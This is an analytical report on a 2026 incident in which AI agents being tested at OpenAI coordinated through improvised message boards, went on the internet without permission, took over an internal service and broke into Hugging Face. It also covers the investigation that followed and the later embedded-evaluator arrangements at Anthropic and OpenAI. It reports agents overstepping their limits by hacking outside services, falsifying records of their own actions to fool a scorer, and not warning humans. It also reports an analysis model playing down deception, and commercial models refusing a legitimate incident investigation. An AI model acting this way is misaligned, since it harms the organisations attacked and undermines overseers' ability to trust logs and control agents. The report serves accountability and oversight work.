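| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents' messages and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
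| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service | The leaders of its security response |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | The public |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
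| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public |

At least two groups at OpenAI had seen the agents' message board before the July security incident. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. They treated the problem as compromised software. OpenAI took the software offline, fixed the faults it had found and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

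OpenAI's warning did not get from one part of the company to another, whereas the early warning about the approach to Dulles airport in 1974 reached United's pilots, though not TWA's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and said in August that it was still reviewing why they hadn't.

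Stronger whistleblower protection would probably not have helped. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team in May was afraid to speak or that a manager silenced it. Someone has to recognise a danger before reporting it to the state, and the responders in June had looked into the activity and decided that the test could continue. It is also unclear whether California's incident rules would have applied, since no one had been hurt.

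### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses a language model to separate serious security alerts from routine ones. It then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. When it told the public and the police about the attack, it still didn't know which model had powered the agents.

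On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to its own agents, which by then were attacking its internal systems. Staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

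In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert on 19 July was internal, but it was about a different attack, and the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the credentials even if Hugging Face had not published anything, but the two companies could then have decided privately how much to tell everyone else. Hugging Face made it much harder to keep the matter quiet by going public first.

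Hugging Face could not explain in its report what had happened inside OpenAI. Only OpenAI had the records showing that the agents' messages went back to May and that this kind of behaviour had become more common while OpenAI was training the research model. OpenAI's search also found other victims. By 28 July it had found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It promised to tell the owners of those services.

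### Six days on site

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, sent three people to OpenAI. Their joint report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

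The main finding of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators also corrected the explanation of why the agents did it. In July, OpenAI had said that they were after the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already work out the answers but believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's own report in August still emphasised the search for solutions, though its accompanying summary described the agents' worries about the scorer. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better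 would not have removed the agents' reason to attack. (OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.)

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It first provided about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down, then about 200 more. On a second visit, in early August, the investigators tested whether these transcripts covered the whole attack. They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. Only three of the agents that had written those 15 messages appeared in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

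It then invited them back for another two days and gave them a much fuller set. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts included the agents that sent well over 95 per cent of the messages. In this larger set, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. Still, auditors can no longer assume that an AI agent's logs are accurate. If the investigation had ended after two days, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the evidence and would not have mentioned that agents had succeeded in altering their records.

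Three people could not read all of this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to rely on the agents' findings without verifying them.

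GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR reports that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case its summary left out that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. The investigators saw no clear case of it lying, but they could not rule that out and were not confident they would have noticed. Using a different company's model for part of the work would have been a useful check. The headline numbers are somewhat more reliable than the accounts of individual agents, because the investigators could count messages directly. However, the figure of 700 attackers also came from the model's classifications.

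### What the investigators could not settle

The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and could only ask the company for data. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but could not rule it out.

The more important gaps were set by the agreement with OpenAI, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the quality of its investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI calls the attack the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and no outsider had the scope to test that description. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents and the data, but did not investigate why the warnings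 in May and June had led nowhere. The only inside account of that failure is therefore OpenAI's.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they said it had not, except where the report notes it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. They admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had to worry about future invitations.

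A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law should require an investigation, modelled on those of the NTSB in aviation, once an incident passes a set level of severity. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had itself called for deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months and would trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work.

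Within these limits, the outsiders added a good deal. They showed OpenAI that its first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. To its credit, OpenAI then handed over more, but another developer could refuse to do so.

### What followed at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts of its own past evaluations for the same fault, though no rule required it to. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Such a search can find incidents that no victim has reported, but the company chooses which records to search and what counts as an incident, and outsiders can't tell what it missed.

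Other developers later disclosed incidents. METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI had also set up improvised message boards.

California later sued OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also opened an inquiry into AI developers, reportedly before OpenAI disclosed its role. If so, the disclosure did not prompt the inquiry, though it may have changed what the agency asked about.

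### Would an audit have found it?

A yearly audit would probably not have taken place between the first sightings in late May and the break-in on 11 July. That period lasted about 46 days, so an audit on a random day of the year would have had roughly a one in eight chance of falling within it.

An auditor present in June would still have needed to interview the right people, which Illinois auditors will have no stated right to do. In the documents, the alert of 27 June might have looked like a success, since the monitoring worked, someone investigated, and someone made a decision. Only an auditor who asked what the agents had been doing, and who had also heard from the team in May, would have had reason to worry. An auditor who hired experts to attack the test environment might have found its weaknesses without a tip, but that would cost much more than the audit Illinois requires.

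OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI expanded that system after studying this attack, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a different one.

OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This internal linking rule removes some of the discretion that let the test continue in June. METR and Redwood did not assess it, but an outside auditor could easily do so by setting off a test alert and timing the response.

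Relying on victims to notice attacks would be no safer. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own detection software, and the attackers' activity was conspicuous. A small hospital with one person looking after its computers might have noticed nothing. Even Hugging Face may have missed a less conspicuous intrusion. On 26 May, during a test, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create files and run a small program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that the test was connected to the July attack. Hugging Face did not mention this intrusion in its disclosure, and OpenAI described it in August after reviewing its own records. In two of the four other accounts they used in July, the agents only read what was there, which gives an owner little to notice.

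METR and Redwood searched the transcripts for any agent that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

### The four questions

Hugging Face's published report did not oblige anyone with access to OpenAI to investigate. METR and Redwood investigated because OpenAI asked them to, and OpenAI set the questions.

The agreement excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the auditor could not check whether reporting channels worked. Yet the clearest failure before the attack was that people who had seen the message board did not get the information to those who could have used it. Future investigators should be able to ask the team that saw the board in May whom it told, and then ask those people what they did.

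On the third question, Hugging Face could report without OpenAI's permission because it had the evidence on its own servers. Evidence from inside OpenAI reached the investigators only through the company, which agreed to provide the fuller transcripts. Reporting almost anything Hugging Face could not see therefore depended on OpenAI's permission.

Hugging Face stopped the attack and told the public before anyone had examined OpenAI, so reporting worked without an audit. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood, however, depended on reporting and began only after both companies had gone public. METR and Redwood would have had nothing to investigate if Hugging Face's software had missed the intrusion and the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone.

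## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided how long they stayed and what they could ask. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outsiders in for longer. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. No law requires either company to host one. The two arrangements differ most in how freely employees may talk to the evaluators, which largely determines whether an audit can include what employees know.

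### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to bring in outside evaluators and committing Anthropic to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio.

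At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Accord is also voluntary, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that description, a company could comply by hiring a firm to read a few selected documents, which is much less than Altman had promised.

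When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it cited its commitments under the Accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support those commitments. The newsletter thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention the pledge, and takes the omission as a sign that the company is backing away from it.

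Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why evaluators themselves wanted to work inside the companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how it responds when they find something worrying.

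Evaluators had already found weaknesses during shorter visits. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small operations outside their developers' control, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

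### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the announcement at length, reports that staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information.

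METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, doesn't say whether Anthropic agreed to private interviews. Even an engineer who is free to share information may prefer not to if her manager can see whom she meets.

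Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator:

- The first tier carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- The second receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge.
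- The third, which so far contains only METR, adds employee-like access to similar publication rights.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilots, and each has different terms.

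**Apollo Research** will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting the controls on them, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

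**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says it will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the reasoning those models write out before answering. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", but it intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

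**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

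**Goodfire** studies what happens inside models as they process information. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
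|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion by models | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Internal access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and documents |
| Employees | May share anything outside the excluded categories | Only those OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
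| Publication | No veto | Own conclusions, with limits on using what employees said | Own report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator discuss the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows an important concession by both companies. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company will read about the internal model, even though the public won't.

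### How an employee's knowledge gets into a report

Suppose an engineer at each company knows her team switched off a monitor for a week while an unreleased model was working on the company's research code. No one recorded it.

At Anthropic, she can tell METR. METR can ask her colleagues about it, look for a gap in the monitor's logs, and publish its conclusions.

At OpenAI, the subject is within Apollo's scope, which includes whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. But if the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. Her employer would therefore find out that she wanted to report the problem before she could do so, and many people in her position would say nothing.

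If she is on the list, she can speak to Apollo, but Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Her tip is still useful because Apollo now knows which week to examine. If the logs show a gap, Apollo can report it as its own finding. If they don't, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about her tip. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would learn that evidence was missing but not what it was.

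Some rule of this kind is defensible, because employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a company would struggle to disprove a false claim from an unnamed engineer. A careful evaluator would look for confirmation anyway. But OpenAI could have protected itself by requiring Apollo to seek its response and print it alongside the claim. The attestation rule gives OpenAI much more control over what Apollo reports, especially about failures that left no written record, which may include how the warnings of May and June came to have no effect.

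Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list and request a statement from the company about things they learn informally.

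Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. OpenAI does have that control, but a limited evaluation can still find something important, as the shorter visits did. The limits matter more if an evaluator finds nothing. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers warn that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding. Transluce's pilot runs until mid-January 2027 and Apollo's until March at the earliest, so it is too soon to know what they will find.

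### The three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three were closely involved in the work on the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The two sides give very different reasons for the dismissals.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood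 this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, and he believes the company fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In an open letter on 8 October, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers said they had acted within the company's working norms. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had coordinated their outside communication with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI systems that are harder to monitor. The letter says Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

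OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they cited a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so. According to thezvi, the company had earlier said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

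OpenAI has not publicly said what the information was, who received it or what the further breach was. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific about its reasons. A company may have good legal grounds for keeping such details private, but outsiders can't tell whether the researchers did something seriously wrong or OpenAI used a minor breach as a pretext. Both could be partly true if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would not have enforced against employees who criticized it less.

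The uncertainty may discourage OpenAI's remaining staff as much as a proven case of retaliation would. Because they don't know exactly what Korbak said to METR, they can't be sure of avoiding the same thing, and their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible, even if they are on the approved list. In the worked example of the developer with 20 projects, this would reduce *r*, the chance that staff report a real breach.

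The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's main recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed evaluators. The November terms give Apollo's contacts clearer rules. But SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to private evaluators, so even approved conversations depend on OpenAI's permission.

### What developers want to keep secret

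Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic says that some details of its safety work could help malicious actors and that others, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an indiscreet evaluator could reveal one company's secrets to the other. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

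The evaluators reply that the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap had caused disputes and redactions. Model architecture is one of the subjects Anthropic excludes. A company may regard a new design as its most valuable secret, but some designs make it much harder to read a model's reasoning and notice harmful plans in it. METR might find that Anthropic's monitors were missing things but be unable to establish that the design was the cause.

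METR therefore asks for about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions has. It need not publish everything it sees. Apollo and Transluce have both accepted redactions in exchange for the right to explain how these affect their conclusions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This is a sensible compromise when a report needs only a few redactions. If most of the evidence is missing, readers have to trust the evaluator's conclusions as they previously had to trust the company's.

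Negotiations over these terms began before either announcement. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was happening, given Altman's promise, and no one had a good answer.

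### Who pays

Evaluators who depend on developers' fees have the same reason to be lenient as the factories' auditors in Gujarat. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will provide computing power, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to turn down a developer's money.

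Goodfire's position is more awkward. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI is Goodfire's client and might try to buy it again, so Goodfire has an obvious reason to stay on good terms.

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access. METR's staff would lose much of their most valuable evidence if Anthropic didn't renew the arrangement, so like the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, they have to worry about being invited back. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. Donors can remove the need for fees, but they can't stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, and they may not want to pay for permanent evaluators at every frontier developer.

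### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to find problems before they hurt the public. The comparison works well for the daily routine, because a METR researcher with a desk at Anthropic can, like a bank examiner, follow a decision as it develops and ask follow-up questions the next day.

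But bank examiners work for a public authority that can legally demand records a bank would rather keep private, order the bank to change its practices, and punish it for refusing. American law also protects bank employees who report suspected violations to a federal banking regulator. METR can ask for records and criticise Anthropic in public, but it can't order Anthropic to fix anything, and it works there only as long as Anthropic lets it. A supervisor with legal powers can begin work without the company's goodwill, though those powers don't guarantee results, as the Credit Suisse case showed.

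METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its criticism while there is still time to act on it. Bank examination reports are normally confidential, so the public may not learn of the examiners' concerns until after a bank has failed.

Another weakness is the small number of evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with what they have access to, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. The shortage makes the clause on employees more valuable, because six people can't read everything and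 need someone to tell them where to look.

### The four questions

Neither company's published terms require the outside evaluator to respond when an employee reports a concern. At Anthropic, METR is free to follow up what an employee tells it. At OpenAI, Apollo can follow up a concern within its four subjects but would need OpenAI's agreement to go beyond them. An embedded evaluator could promise to record each credible concern from staff and state in its report how many it had examined. Neither company would have to reveal a secret.

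Evaluators don't have to check that reporting channels work either. METR's remit at Anthropic includes the company's practices, so it could ask staff whether they trust the internal channels. None of the four OpenAI assessments covers staff trust in reporting channels. They also don't cover whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. After the dismissals, the most useful question for an outside evaluator to ask at OpenAI might be whether staff are afraid to talk.

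The answer to the third question is close to yes for METR at Anthropic. Anthropic has given its staff permission in advance, so an employee can go to METR without asking about each conversation. However, Anthropic could withdraw that permission, and the law wouldn't protect the employee if it did. For Apollo at OpenAI, the answer is no, because OpenAI approves who may speak and can keep what they say out of the published report unless Apollo confirms it independently.

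The evaluators at both companies could keep testing models even if no employee spoke to them, and employees could still contact the state if the evaluators left. But both sets of evaluators depend on the company's consent. A developer with something serious to hide could end the arrangement or let a pilot expire, and employees who knew about the problem would then have to report it to a state office that has never seen the company's systems.
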